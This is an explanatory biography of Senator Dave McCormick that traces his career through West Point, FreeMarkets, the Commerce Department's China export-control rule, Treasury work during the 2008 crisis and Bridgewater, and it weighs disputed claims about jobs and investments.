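# Dave McCormick: Career from West Point to the United States Senate

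## Education, the Army and FreeMarkets, 1983–2005

Dave McCormick has been a Republican senator from Pennsylvania since January 2025. Twenty years ago he ran the federal office that administers export controls, the rules that ban sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad or require a government license to do so. The United States now uses those rules to limit China's access to advanced AI chips. McCormick sits on the Senate committees that handle export controls and energy, both of which are important to AI policy.

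His posts, in order of time:

- 1987–1992: Army officer, leaving as a captain
- 1996: doctorate at Princeton University
- 1996–1999: consultant at McKinsey & Company in Pittsburgh
- December 1999–July 2004: FreeMarkets, a Pittsburgh software company (president from October 2002, chief executive from January 2003)
- July 2004–September 2005: president of Ariba, the California company that bought FreeMarkets
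- October 2005–August 2006: under secretary of commerce for industry and security
- August 2006–August 2007: deputy national security adviser for international economic affairs
- August 2007–January 2009: under secretary of the treasury for international affairs
- 2009–January 2022: Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund, meaning a lightly regulated investment fund for institutions and wealthy clients that can bet on prices rising or falling (president, then co-chief executive from 2017 and sole chief executive from 2020)
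- Since January 2025: US senator, after losing a primary in 2022 and winning the 2024 election

### West Point, the Gulf War and Princeton

McCormick grew up in Bloomsburg, a Pennsylvania college town. One of the state's senators nominated him to the US Military Academy at West Point, according to the *Official Bio for U.S. Senator David H. McCormick* from his Senate office. He studied mechanical engineering, co-captained the wrestling team and graduated in 1987. He then completed parachute training and Ranger School, the Army's course in leading small units in combat, where he was the honor graduate. He joined the 82nd Airborne Division, a parachute division based at Fort Bragg, North Carolina.

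McCormick went to Iraq with the first wave of American troops in the 1991 Gulf War. He was executive officer, or second in command, of a 130-soldier combat engineering company whose job was to clear minefields and destroy enemy munitions. He received the Bronze Star for his service and left the Army in 1992.

McCormick earned a doctorate in public and international affairs at Princeton, where he wrote his dissertation on the Army he had just left. Between 1989 and 1996, the active-duty Army shrank from 770,000 soldiers to fewer than 500,000. *The Downsized Warrior*, the 1998 book that grew out of the dissertation, examines how the Army carried out these cuts, what they had in common with the cutbacks after earlier wars, and how they affected officers' morale and commitment. McCormick drew on Pentagon documents and, according to the publisher, hundreds of interviews with officers of all ranks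 and with senior civilian and military leaders.

According to the publisher's summary, McCormick argued that the Army's leaders failed to make a persuasive political case for a larger force and then cut deeply, especially among officers. He credited them with making the cuts humanely and precisely, but concluded that the cuts had undermined morale and left problems serious enough to threaten the institution. He also offered the Army's experience as a lesson for companies that have to shrink, and he was running a company himself less than five years after the book came out.

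### How FreeMarkets worked

Glen Meakem founded FreeMarkets in 1995 to run reverse auctions, in which suppliers compete for a buyer's order by bidding the price down. Its customers were large purchasers of industrial parts, raw materials, commodities and services. According to the prospectus that Ariba and FreeMarkets (2004) sent to shareholders before merging, FreeMarkets' staff first helped the buyer find and screen suppliers. They then prepared a request for quotation that specified the order in enough detail for every supplier to price the same thing. The suppliers, who could be anywhere in the world, then logged in and bid against each other in real time.

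Here is an example with invented numbers. A manufacturer needs 10,000 pump housings and has been paying $50 each, or $500,000 in all. Three suppliers pass the screening. Supplier A opens at $49, B bids $46, C bids $44, A bids $42 and B bids $41. Nobody goes lower, and the auction closes. At $41 each, the order costs $410,000, a saving of $90,000. FreeMarkets charged fixed monthly fees and, under some contracts, a variable fee based on purchase volume or savings. If this contract gave it 5 percent of the savings, it would collect another $4,500.

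In the example, the manufacturer starts the next year from $41 and the suppliers have less room to lower their prices, which is a problem for this business. Ariba and FreeMarkets warned shareholders that the more efficient a supply market became, the less likely customers were to find large savings there again.

People can also disagree about what counts as a saving, because the answer depends on the starting price. The US Postal Service was a FreeMarkets customer, and its Office of Inspector General found in *Use of Reverse Auctions* (2004) that the auctions had met users' requirements without damaging relations with suppliers. The Postal Service had identified savings, but its criteria for calculating them were still incomplete.

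### Growth, losses and the sale to Ariba

FreeMarkets began trading on the Nasdaq on December 10, 1999, near the top of the dot-com boom. It closed the year with $210 million in cash and marketable investments, about nine times its revenue for the year. McCormick joined as a vice president in the same month as the offering. His 2024 campaign described the decision to go public as a joint effort of the company's leaders, including him, according to WHYY's *David McCormick claims he created ‘hundreds of jobs’ in Pennsylvania* (2024). Given when he joined, he is unlikely to have had much part in that decision.

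McCormick rose quickly, becoming president in October 2002 and chief executive in January 2003, according to the prospectus. Some later biographies put both promotions a year too early, but a newspaper profile from the time, by Franken (2002) in *Pittsburgh Newsmaker*, matches the prospectus on when he became president. In the profile, McCormick explained that he had until then been responsible mainly for sales and customer service, and that he now oversaw all day-to-day operations. The table below combines the prospectus's financial figures with headcounts that WESA's *Spot check* (2024) took from company filings.

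| Year | McCormick's post at year end | Revenue ($ million) | Net loss ($ million) | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Vice president | 23.1 | 21.8 | 376 |
| 2000 | Senior vice president | 90.5 | 156.4 | 968 |
| 2001 | Executive vice president | 155.3 | 295.2 | – |
| 2002 | President | 170.4 | 17.6 | 1,068 |
| 2003 | President and chief executive | 138.7 | 30.9 | 967 |

FreeMarkets' large loss in 2001 came mostly from an accounting charge of about $252 million to write down goodwill, the amount by which the price of an acquired business exceeds the value of its identifiable assets. The 19 percent fall in revenue in 2003, McCormick's first year as chief executive, was a problem with the business itself. Customers were moving from FullSource, the version in which FreeMarkets' staff did the work, to a cheaper one that let them run their own auctions, and the new sales did not make up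 for the lost ones. The weak economy also hurt, but McCormick took some of the blame in his later book *Superpower in Peril*. In a passage that WHYY quotes, he wrote that FreeMarkets had not moved fast enough toward selling software as an online service, and that he had not built a team capable of changing the business model in time.

By then a sale was under discussion. WHYY reported that McCormick opened the talks with Ariba, a competitor that sold software for managing company purchasing. But according to the prospectus, which includes a letter from both chief executives, Ariba's Robert Calderoni contacted McCormick in June 2003 and suggested a meeting. As late as October, FreeMarkets' board reaffirmed its support for staying independent but allowed McCormick to keep talking.

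The companies announced the deal on January 23, 2004. FreeMarkets shareholders would receive 2.25 Ariba shares and $2.00 in cash for each share they held. Ariba (2004) valued the transaction at about $493 million, using its own closing share price from the day before. That made a FreeMarkets share worth $10.33, some 23 percent above its market price of $8.41. Because the exchange ratio was fixed, the value of the offer dropped when Ariba's shares then fell by half. By May 17, six weeks before shareholders voted, the offer was worth $6.07 per share, roughly two-fifths less than at the announcement. The $493 million figure that appears in nearly every account of McCormick's career is the deal's value on the day it was announced.

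The money from FreeMarkets' merger with Ariba did not all go to McCormick, contrary to what a 2024 Democratic attack ad implied. The FreeMarkets executives and directors who pledged to vote for the merger together held about 3.7 percent of the company's shares, or 12.4 percent including shares they had the right to acquire. McCormick still benefited from the merger. As president of Ariba, he earned a salary of $500,000, up from $350,000, with a target bonus of $300,000 and grants of stock and options. When he resigned in September 2005 to join the Commerce Department, he received another $1.7 million in severance, according to WHYY.

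### The dispute over Pittsburgh jobs

In the 2022 Republican primary, ads for his rival Mehmet Oz accused McCormick of cutting jobs in Pittsburgh and creating them overseas. In *Ads Attacking Dave McCormick* (2022), FactCheck.org traced the charge to a February 2003 story in the Pittsburgh Tribune-Review. FreeMarkets had laid off 50 people at its headquarters that January, and the newspaper reported that the company would open a center in India with more than 100 employees to monitor online auctions. McCormick said FreeMarkets would spend $4.2 million on the center over two years.

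McCormick replied that he had to eliminate 40 to 50 jobs in Pittsburgh, but that the cuts had nothing to do with outsourcing. Two former colleagues backed him. Karen Kovatch, who handled FreeMarkets' communications at the time, said the layoffs affected administrative and managerial roles and were unrelated to outsourcing. Amit Bhatia, who built the Indian operation, said that Meakem had hired him in 1999, long before McCormick became chief executive, and that the office had "zero impact" on Pittsburgh.

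FreeMarkets opened its first Indian office in 2000, as Bhatia says, but the claim of "zero impact" is harder to accept. InternetNews' *FreeMarkets Opens India Office* records that Meakem gave low-cost research on suppliers as one reason for being there when the office opened. By March 2004 the center at Gurgaon, outside Delhi, had 85 staff, 25 of them engineers. Rediff's *FreeMarkets to recruit 25 engineers in India* (2004) quoted a senior vice president's plan to hire up to 25 more engineers and reported that the company planned to move key product development to India. This evidence is consistent with Kovatch's account of the 50 people who lost their jobs in January 2003, and it casts some doubt on the idea that the Indian staff did only work that would never have been done in Pittsburgh.

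FreeMarkets' headcounts are consistent with jobs moving from Pittsburgh to India but don't prove it. WESA found that between 2002 and the end of 2003, employment fell from 758 to 702 in North America and rose from 119 to 190 in Asia and Australia. The company's totals imply that employment in the rest of the world, mainly Europe, fell from 191 to 75. The deepest cuts of McCormick's first year as chief executive were therefore in Europe, where the company closed its Brussels office. Nobody has produced a document that traces a particular job from Pittsburgh to India, and WHYY, after reviewing the filings, judged it impossible to know whether any had moved.

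McCormick's figure of "40 to 50" is incomplete, though. FreeMarkets' *Form 10-Q* (2004) lists two rounds of cuts to the global workforce, 79 positions in early 2003 and 69 in early 2004, each about 7 percent of staff, but does not break them down by city. WHYY reported that the second round cut 77 people, 45 of them at the Pittsburgh headquarters. If that is right, Pittsburgh lost about 95 jobs in the two rounds, and McCormick's figure covers only one of them.

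The merger brought more job cuts. The two companies expected to save at least $25 million a year by removing duplicate functions, and McCormick testified in July 2004 that they planned to eliminate FreeMarkets' technology development organization completely. WHYY reports that the merged company had lost 250 positions by December 2005, at least 100 of them in Pittsburgh. Calderoni has defended McCormick, saying he insisted on keeping jobs in the city and pushed Ariba to move some there from California. WESA's figures give this some support. Pittsburgh employment fell from 650 when the companies announced the sale to about 500 half a year later, but that was still more than at any other Ariba office. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Ariba's McCormick picked for job at Commerce* (June 2005) put the local workforce at about 600.

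McCormick's own claims about jobs also need correcting. His 2024 campaign website, which Ballotpedia's *David McCormick (Pennsylvania)* reproduces, credited him with experience "creating hundreds of Western Pennsylvania jobs" as a former chief executive. FreeMarkets did add hundreds of jobs while he worked there, but most of the growth came in 2000, when he was two or three levels below the top. He can fairly claim some credit for the later part of that growth, as head of sales. The company shrank while he was chief executive, and at the end of 2003 it had one fewer employee than at the end of 2000.

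Critics also make a broader charge, separate from any about jobs at FreeMarkets itself, that the company helped its customers buy from abroad. *David McCormick taught other companies how to outsource jobs*, published by the partisan outlet Heartland Signal (2023), quotes a 2004 interview in which McCormick called a program for sourcing from low-cost countries "a key differentiator for Ariba". *McCormick denies outsourcing allegations despite offshoring expertise* (Israel, 2022), which a Democratic group reposted, reported that McCormick told a Pittsburgh radio station his businesses had never been involved in outsourcing, though in a 2005 newspaper interview he had talked up his experience with sending jobs offshore. Both sources are hostile, but the charge fits what the company sold. An auction that lets suppliers anywhere in the world underbid a buyer's current supplier will send some orders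 overseas, and Ariba advertised help with buying overseas.

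## Export controls and the financial crisis, 2005–2009

McCormick joined the Commerce Department in October 2005 as under secretary for industry and security, after almost six years at companies that helped manufacturers buy from suppliers around the world. He ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls on dual-use items, meaning products and technologies with both civilian and military uses. The bureau writes the regulations, decides license applications and has its own special agents to enforce the rules.

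### How export licensing works

Most American goods can leave the country without a license. To find out whether a product needs one, the exporter first checks the Commerce Control List, which gives each listed item a classification number and a reason for control, such as national security or missile technology. The exporter then checks the destination, because an item may need a license for one country but not another. Finally, the exporter has to consider the buyer and the intended use. Even an item that normally ships freely needs a license if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that it will be put to a prohibited use, such as a weapons of mass destruction program.

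If the sale needs a license, the exporter applies to the bureau, which can consult the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. For many sales to China the exporter must also get a statement about the buyer from China's Ministry of Commerce. American officials rely on these statements when they visit Chinese sites to check that the goods are being used as promised. The rules also cover re-exports from a third country and the release of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. (Renting chips over the internet raises a separate problem, which McCormick's present bill on cloud access addresses.)

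### The China rule

In 2006 many items on the control list needed no license for China, so a Chinese weapons plant could buy them as easily as a civilian factory could. McCormick proposed changing this in *Win-Win High Technology Trade With China*, a speech he gave in June 2006 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He argued that the government should consider the buyer and the purpose as well as the product. He wanted a Chinese company to be able to buy American chips for stereos or a child's Game Boy, but not for advanced missiles or submarines. He also argued that composite materials that help China build airliners should not end up in its next fighter jet.

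The bureau published the proposed rule on July 6, 2006. It would have required a license for items in 47 categories that otherwise needed none for China, but only when the exporter knew of a military end-use. This meant making, running or maintaining weapons and other military equipment. In exchange, the proposal created the validated end-user authorization. A Chinese company that the US government had cleared in advance as a civilian buyer could receive listed controlled items without a license for each sale.

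McCormick mainly argued that security and trade "need not be a zero sum game". Clearing reliable buyers in advance would free exporters from applying for licenses on potentially hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and would let officials focus on riskier cases. It would also give Chinese companies a commercial reason to open their books and behave well. McCormick predicted that the new restriction would cost little in lost markets and substantially improve security.

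This argument depends on being able to tell civilian buyers from military ones. The Washington Times (2006), which interviewed McCormick about the proposal, also reported US intelligence officials' view that Chinese industry made no such distinction and that the same factories produced refrigerators and missiles. It cited a 1995 case in which three Chinese companies were caught making military aircraft with McDonnell Douglas machine tools that Washington had approved only for commercial aircraft parts. McCormick's answer was to make American exporters responsible for preventing diversion and Chinese importers responsible for showing how they used the goods. Missing goods would be a "red flag" about the importer, but inspectors could discover the diversion only after the technology had reached China.

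### What industry objected to and what changed

In December 2006, 24 business associations asked the commerce secretary to withdraw and reconsider the proposal, according to the National Foreign Trade Council's *Twenty-four Associations Urge Secretary of Commerce to Consider Costly Implications* (2006). They argued that America's allies would not impose the same controls and that Chinese buyers could get many of the goods at home or from other countries, so American companies would lose sales without keeping the products from the Chinese military. The associations estimated that the proposal would cost the US economy well over $100 million a year.

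The bureau received 57 comments totaling more than 1,000 pages. It published its answers with the final rule that June and conceded several of the objections (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2007). It acknowledged that some European governments had said they would not adopt similar controls on China. After commenters complained that the definition of military end-use was vague, the bureau rewrote it using terms that exporters already knew from an older rule on microprocessors.

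To address the complaint that the goods were available elsewhere, the bureau reviewed each of the 47 categories again. It considered how useful the items were to a military, whether China could get them without American suppliers, and how much of them American companies sold there, giving the most weight to military usefulness. The items it dropped included a group of products with basic encryption. The proposal would have restricted them while still allowing products with stronger encryption into China under an exception, which would have given companies a reason to add encryption just to escape the rule.

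| | Proposed rule, July 2006 | Final rule, June 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Items that need a license if the exporter knows of a military end-use | 47 categories | 31 full or partial categories, covering about 20 product areas |
| Test for items already controlled for national security | "Material contribution" to China's military capabilities | "Direct and significant contribution", the standard since 1983, now applied to military capabilities as a whole |
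| Chinese government statement about the buyer | For licensed exports above $5,000 | For most licensed exports above $50,000 |

The 31 categories included aircraft engines, lasers, underwater systems, inertial navigation systems and some composites. The higher threshold for Chinese government statements was meant to keep the number of statements at about 500 to 600 a year, even though the requirement now covered more types of goods.

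The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the military end-use control would impose new license requirements on about $5 million worth of goods a year and cost exporters at most $500,000. The associations' figure of $100 million was for the broader proposal, so it is not directly comparable. McCormick had said that American high-tech exports to China were more than $12 billion a year, and $5 million is about 0.04 percent of that. He was right that the restriction would cost little, at least once the bureau had narrowed it. But a control that affects so little trade probably can't do much to slow a military buildup, unless the few sales it stops are unusually important.

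McCormick had left Commerce in August 2006, a month after the proposal came out, and others finished the rule. He joined the staff of the National Security Council, which took part in the review, so he may have had some influence on the final text.

### Validated end-users after 2007

To become a validated end-user, a company needed a record of purely civilian work and had to accept visits by American officials. A committee from several departments had 30 days to decide on a complete application. Approval covered only the items that fit the company's business, so a chemical factory could not use it to buy chipmaking equipment. Some exporters worried that a rejection would in effect blacklist a company, so the bureau stated in the rule that a rejection would not create any new license requirement.

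Only five companies had qualified for the program by February 2008, Mario Mancuso, then head of the bureau, said in a speech (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2008). McCormick had spoken of a "careful balance" between commerce and security, but Mancuso denied that the bureau balanced the two. He argued that nothing was worth trading security for, and that civilian exports were justified because they kept American industry strong, which the country's military lead depended on.

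In 2024 the Commerce Department extended the authorization to data centers abroad, so approved operators could receive advanced AI chips without a license for each shipment. In 2025 it withdrew the authorization from foreign-owned chip plants in China, including those of Samsung and SK Hynix.

### The White House and sovereign wealth funds

From August 2006 to August 2007, McCormick was deputy national security adviser. According to his official Treasury biography, he was responsible for international economic policy, foreign assistance and humanitarian affairs, and was President Bush's personal representative to the G8, the group of eight large industrialized countries. He then became under secretary of the treasury for international affairs, working for Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson, a former head of Goldman Sachs.

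One of McCormick's first big subjects at the Treasury was sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds financed by foreign-exchange earnings and managed separately from official reserves. In *Testimony Before the Committee on Financial Services*, McCormick (2008) told the House that nearly 40 such funds existed, about twice as many as in 2000, and that they managed between $1.9 trillion and $2.9 trillion. This was at most 1.5 percent of the world's financial assets, but more than all hedge funds managed. About two-thirds of the money belonged to funds built on exports of oil and other commodities. Most of the rest came from countries such as China that had accumulated more foreign currency than they needed for reserves.

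McCormick saw these funds as useful investors because they borrowed little and nobody could force them to sell in a panic. But he worried that a government might invest for political reasons, that its companies might compete unfairly with private ones, and that large hidden positions could unsettle markets. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury, already reviewed foreign takeovers for threats to national security. For the other problems, McCormick wanted voluntary standards. The International Monetary Fund would write them for the funds. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, would write matching ones for the countries that received the money, so that those countries did not use the funds as an excuse for protectionism.

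McCormick expected funds to follow the standards to protect their reputations, since a fund that rejected them would appear to have something to hide. By October 2008 the funds had agreed on a set of principles, which McCormick called a landmark in *Prepared Statement by U.S. Treasury Under Secretary David H. McCormick* (2008). The agreement he had asked for took about a year, but no one could force a fund to follow it.

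### "When China succeeds, the United States succeeds"

McCormick used this line in a speech at Peking University on September 20, 2007, which China Daily covered in *Washington promises better trade ties* (2007). He was there to argue for a more flexible Chinese currency. Many in Congress believed that China kept the yuan artificially cheap to help its exporters, and some wanted to punish it with legislation.

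In *Rebalancing the U.S.-China Economic Relationship*, the text of the speech, McCormick argued for a stronger yuan mostly in terms of China's own interests. A cheap currency makes imports expensive for Chinese households and rewards companies for producing for foreigners. If the yuan rose, imports would get cheaper and companies would have more reason to produce for Chinese customers, which McCormick said would create more jobs. China's central bank would also be freer to fight inflation. He acknowledged that a stronger yuan would not significantly reduce the American trade deficit, which he blamed on low saving in the United States, but said it would benefit the United States by removing a major cause of "perceived unfairness".

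Four months later, in *U.S.-China Economic Engagement* (2008), he told the Council on Foreign Relations in New York that patience was working. The yuan had risen about 15 percent against the dollar since China stopped pegging it in July 2005, and about 4 percent in the previous three months. He wanted the rise to continue and said the administration would bring trade cases where talks failed, but he warned against "punitive legislation". He also argued in a magazine article, *The great China challenge*, that America succeeds when China does. McCormick later broke with the free-trade position he defended in these years.

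### The 2008 crisis

Investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on September 15, 2008, and lending between financial institutions began to freeze. Paulson's 2010 memoir, *On the Brink*, describes what McCormick did next, as summarized by Pethokoukis in *A Key Position Still Empty*. Paulson wrote that McCormick helped secure a Japanese bank's $9 billion investment in Morgan Stanley, handled the worries of foreign investors, finance ministers and central bankers, and kept in constant contact with the Chinese government to try to stop Chinese banks from pulling their cash out of American money market funds. These funds hold short-term debt, and their customers treat them much like bank accounts. Paulson was McCormick's boss and was also defending his own record, so his claims are more credible where other evidence supports them.

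Euromoney's *Japan's banks are in trouble again* confirms the investment, naming the bank as Mitsubishi UFJ and giving the same amount. McCormick's part in it is harder to verify. In the Miller Center's *Financial Crisis of 2008 Oral History*, recorded ten years later, Paulson said that McCormick had worked with Japan's finance minister and that he, Paulson, had written the minister a letter. McCormick said the Japanese feared that if Washington later rescued Morgan Stanley, it might wipe out the value of their shares, as it had largely done to the shareholders of other rescued companies. Paulson also said that the White House had been ready to have Bush call China's president about Morgan Stanley, but that the Chinese pulled back. These accounts are first-hand, but they come from the two men with the most reason to remember the events favorably.

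McCormick's work with China is better documented, because a US embassy cable about his visit to Beijing on October 19 and 20 later leaked. According to the cable, published in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2008), he met Vice Premier Wang Qishan, the head of the central bank and other financial officials. They wanted to know whether the United States stood behind the debt of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two mortgage companies it had taken over in September. McCormick told them that it did in practice. The Treasury had not formally guaranteed the debt, but it had signed contracts to put up to $100 billion into each company, and breaking them would take an unprecedented act of Congress.

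China's sovereign wealth fund had lost money on its American investments, and its general manager, Gao Xiqing, warned McCormick that there would be trouble in China if Washington seemed to have treated Mitsubishi better than the fund. McCormick promised equal treatment and pointed out that the Treasury's new stake in Morgan Stanley ranked equally with the fund's, not ahead of it.

The embassy reported that the officials appreciated his visit during a crisis, and that a Chinese government working group met afterward to discuss it. It's much less clear whether he changed what China did. According to the same cable, the Chinese government did not want to destabilize anything, because American weakness hurt China too. The cable does not cover the weeks right after Lehman's failure, so it can't confirm Paulson's claim about the money market funds.

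McCormick also helped draft the joint plan of the G7, the group of seven rich countries whose finance ministers met in Washington on October 10. In the Miller Center interview he recalled bringing Paulson a long draft that morning, which "we all hated". After an unusually blunt discussion among the ministers, Paulson suggested using his own talking points instead. McCormick and his fellow deputies turned these into a short statement with five commitments. As Paulson remembered them, the governments would:

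- keep systemically important institutions from failing
- put public money into banks if necessary
- keep credit markets supplied with cash
- protect savers
- help homeowners

The plan gave countries a common framework at a time when they were rescuing their own banks at their neighbors' expense. Joshua Bolten, Bush's chief of staff, also credited McCormick and a few others with organizing the first summit of G20 leaders, which brought in China, Brazil and other emerging economies that November. McCormick said he didn't want to overstate the importance of the international work, since others had done so much of the big work.

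### Questions about Lehman in Hong Kong

From Beijing, McCormick went to Hong Kong. In his prepared speech there, *Financial Turmoil and the Global Economy* (2008), he blamed the crisis on years of easy money, loose mortgage lending and complacency among investors and regulators. According to AsianInvestor's *US Treasury official put on the spot*, the audience was more interested in why the government had arranged a sale of the investment bank Bear Stearns in March but let Lehman fail in September.

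McCormick gave several reasons why the government had not supported Lehman as it had Bear Stearns. Investors had speculated about Lehman's fate for months, and the Treasury had hoped this had reduced the risk. Unlike Bear Stearns, Lehman had no buyer, and its balance sheet was too big for the Federal Reserve to support in the same way. Congress had also not yet given the Treasury the power to buy stakes in financial companies. McCormick said that with the powers the Treasury had by October, "it would be a different situation".

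The point about missing powers is the strongest of these, and Paulson made it too. The claim that there was no buyer leaves out Barclays, a British bank that wanted to buy Lehman until British regulators blocked the deal at the last moment, as Paulson and McCormick both described in the oral history. Size is a weak explanation on its own, because the Federal Reserve rescued the huge insurer AIG in the same week. Paulson later explained that AIG owned sound insurance businesses that could serve as collateral for a loan and Lehman had nothing comparable. The economist Laurence Ball disputed this, arguing that Lehman was solvent, which Paulson flatly rejected.

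Someone in Hong Kong also asked whether free-market economics was dead, now that a Republican administration was buying stakes in banks. McCormick called the purchases the least bad alternative and said the government should get out of owning banks as quickly as possible. He admitted it was "a humbling time" to be giving other countries economic advice, but he urged China not to turn away from open markets. He told the audience that the big policy risk for 2009 was protectionism, in the United States as well as in China.

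## Bridgewater and two Senate campaigns, 2009–2024

After leaving the Treasury in 2009, McCormick joined Bridgewater Associates, the world's largest hedge fund firm, in Westport, Connecticut. He had met its founder, Ray Dalio, during the financial crisis, when Dalio was pressing the Bush administration to respond more forcefully. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China, Pa. teachers, and a ‘cult-like’ culture* (2024), Bridgewater usually bets on broad economic trends, such as the rise or fall of a currency, rather than individual companies. In 2020 it had about 300 clients, including pension funds and other large institutions.

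Bridgewater has two main families of funds. The Pure Alpha funds are designed to make money whichever way markets move, and Bridgewater charges high fees for them. It charges a low fixed fee for the All Weather funds and takes no share of their profits. Bridgewater's income therefore depends largely on how well Pure Alpha does.

### What McCormick was responsible for

McCormick started at Bridgewater as president. In 2012 Dalio made him co-chief executive with Greg Jensen, then removed him about 18 months later for not doing the job well enough. McCormick described the episode in a podcast interview, excerpted by tigergao in *Interview with Bridgewater CEO David McCormick*. At the time, he thought Dalio simply wanted to come back. He later said both explanations were probably true, and "I definitely wasn't doing well enough."

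He stayed on as president, became co-chief executive again in 2017, this time with Eileen Murray, and became sole chief executive in April 2020 after Murray left. Before that, he reportedly turned down an offer to be deputy secretary of defense in the first Trump administration.

In these jobs, McCormick ran the business, including its staff, client relationships and technology, while Dalio, Jensen and Bob Prince chose the investments as co-chief investment officers. Institutional Investor's *Bridgewater Is Having a Bad Year. David McCormick Has a Plan* described Dalio, who was still chairman, as the firm's "undisputed power center" even after McCormick became sole chief executive.

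This division of labor matters because both of McCormick's Senate opponents attacked him over Bridgewater's investments. His 2024 campaign said that blaming him for individual trades was like blaming a baseball team's general manager for every pitch. But Chapman, de Puy Kamp and Tolan of CNN reported in *Senate candidate Dave McCormick led hedge fund* that he had told a think tank audience in 2023, "I was the CEO, so whatever we did, I'm responsible for." The general manager comparison is reasonable for single stocks, but it works less well for decisions about which countries to expand in and which clients to pursue, which are part of running the business.

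### The losses of 2020

Bridgewater managed about $168 billion at the end of 2019. Its funds were positioned for rising markets when Covid-19 reached the United States, and its flagship fund, Pure Alpha II, lost 23 percent in the first quarter of 2020. Burton explained in *The losses continue to pile up for hedge fund king Ray Dalio* (2020) that Bridgewater then cut its risk as the market crashed and was slow to increase it again. The firm had correctly recommended buying stocks and gold but held too little of them to benefit much from the rebound.

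For the full year, the standard version of Pure Alpha lost 7.6 percent and a version with more borrowed money lost 12.6 percent, according to Fox Business' *Hedge fund Bridgewater shakes up leadership after a losing year*. The average hedge fund gained 11.6 percent. Cyprus Mail's *World's top hedge funds post highest in decade earnings for 2020* (2021) reported that LCH, which ranks hedge fund managers, estimated Bridgewater's losses at $12.1 billion. Bridgewater pointed out that most of its funds had made money.

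McCormick's response was mainly about clients and costs:

- He planned to give customized advice to fewer clients, and to reach new investors in Latin America and Asia through partner firms.
- He promoted software that let clients test their whole portfolios against possible shocks, including the money they kept elsewhere.
- Bridgewater cut its workforce from roughly 1,600 at the end of June to about 1,400 by the end of September, and made more cuts later in the year.
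- He appointed a deputy chief executive and created an investment committee, so that fewer decisions depended on Dalio, Prince and Jensen.

The funds recovered, but much of the recovery came after McCormick resigned on January 3, 2022. Bridgewater put Pure Alpha's gain from its 2020 low to mid-April 2022 at more than 50 percent, including a 24.8 percent gain in 2022. That means the fund gained roughly 20 percent between the low and his departure. This was not quite enough to make up for a fall of more than 20 percent, because a fund that loses a fifth of its value has to gain a quarter to recover.

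### Complaints from clients and former employees

One of the disappointed clients was the pension fund for Pennsylvania's public school employees. Its relationship with Bridgewater began in 2004, five years before McCormick joined the firm. Bridgewater at one point managed almost $5 billion for the fund, more than any other firm, and collected almost $700 million in fees over the years. The fund had voted to pull all its money out of Bridgewater's hedge fund products by 2022. Joe Torsella, a Democrat and former state treasurer who sat on the fund's board, called the arrangement "a very bad deal for Pennsylvania and a very good deal for Bridgewater." McCormick's campaign replied that Bridgewater had earned billions for the pensions of teachers, firefighters and police officers. The Inquirer found that the state's portfolio grew, but that its returns after fees were at times lower than those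 of cheap index funds.

Murray sued Bridgewater in July 2020, accusing it of withholding pay she was owed after she disclosed a dispute over gender discrimination and unequal pay. They later settled. In *The Firm*, a 2023 book about Dalio, the journalist Rob Copeland wrote that McCormick had warned a departing employee that she would be in litigation for the rest of her life if she broke her nondisclosure agreement. She had signed it after managers discovered her relationship with a male colleague. Bridgewater called the book "false and misleading." The McCormick campaign declined to comment on the episode but sent the Inquirer a statement in which his former chief of staff, a woman, praised his integrity and said many women had felt supported by him.

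### The China business

Bridgewater opened a subsidiary in Shanghai in 2016 and launched a China fund in 2018. In November 2021 it raised 8 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion) for a new private fund there. Investors bought into a trust product overseen by the state-owned China Resources Trust, and Bridgewater's Chinese branch advised on the investments, according to Business Insider. In December, Bloomberg's *Bridgewater CEO Clashes With Dalio Over China Before Senate Race* reported that the new money brought the total Bridgewater managed inside China to more than 10 billion yuan.

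Steck's CNN article *McCormick wants the US to divest from China* gave a much larger figure, reporting that the fund launched in 2018 had grown to $6.15 billion by March 2022. The two outlets were probably counting different things, since the business is unlikely to have almost quadrupled in four months. The business kept growing after McCormick left, and by the end of 2025 it managed more than 60 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *Fresh Bridgewater China Quotas Draw Frenzied Demand From Affluent Investors* (2026).

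Bridgewater also bought Chinese shares for clients elsewhere. Steck found that the firm's disclosed holdings of Chinese companies traded on American exchanges grew from $1.6 million in one company in mid-2017 to $1.77 billion in 47 companies at the end of 2021. It held another $779 million indirectly, through funds that track a group of shares. Together these made up about 1.7 percent of the roughly $150 billion Bridgewater managed, close to the 2 percent McCormick gave in his 2023 book for the firm's total holdings in China.

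Bridgewater's choice of companies raises a more damaging question. In June 2021 the US government put a subsidiary of a Chinese energy company on a trade blacklist over abuses against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Bridgewater more than doubled its shares in the parent company over the rest of that year. It also bought shares in a credit services company a year after the Commerce Department blacklisted that company's parent for helping to procure goods for military use in China, a kind of trade McCormick had tried to restrict in 2006. When The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Dave McCormick’s former company invested in Chinese manufacturers of military equipment* (2024) reported on similar holdings, McCormick replied that they showed why the government needed to crack down on China.

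McCormick broke publicly with Dalio while considering a Senate run. In a television interview at the end of November 2021, a journalist asked Dalio how he could invest in a country where the government made people disappear. Dalio compared the Chinese state to "a strict parent." On a staff call that Thursday about reports that he might run, McCormick said he disagreed and had argued with Dalio about China for years.

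### Bets against Pennsylvania companies

A short position is an investment that gains when a share price falls. The investor borrows a share, sells it for, say, $50, buys it back later at $40, returns it to the lender and keeps the $10. If the price rises, the investor loses money.

In October 2024, Chapman and colleagues reported that Bridgewater had shorted nearly 50 companies based in Pennsylvania while McCormick was chief executive or co-chief executive. They used filings to the Labor Department by one fund, the Bridgewater Equity Fund, which invested in or shorted more than 2,000 companies between 2017 and 2021. The filings list positions only at the end of each year.

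| Company | Short position | At the end of |
|---|---|---|
| Hershey | More than $25 million | 2018 |
| Comcast | Nearly $12 million | 2019 |
| Penn National Gaming | More than $16 million | 2021 |
| US Steel | More than $6 million | 2021 |

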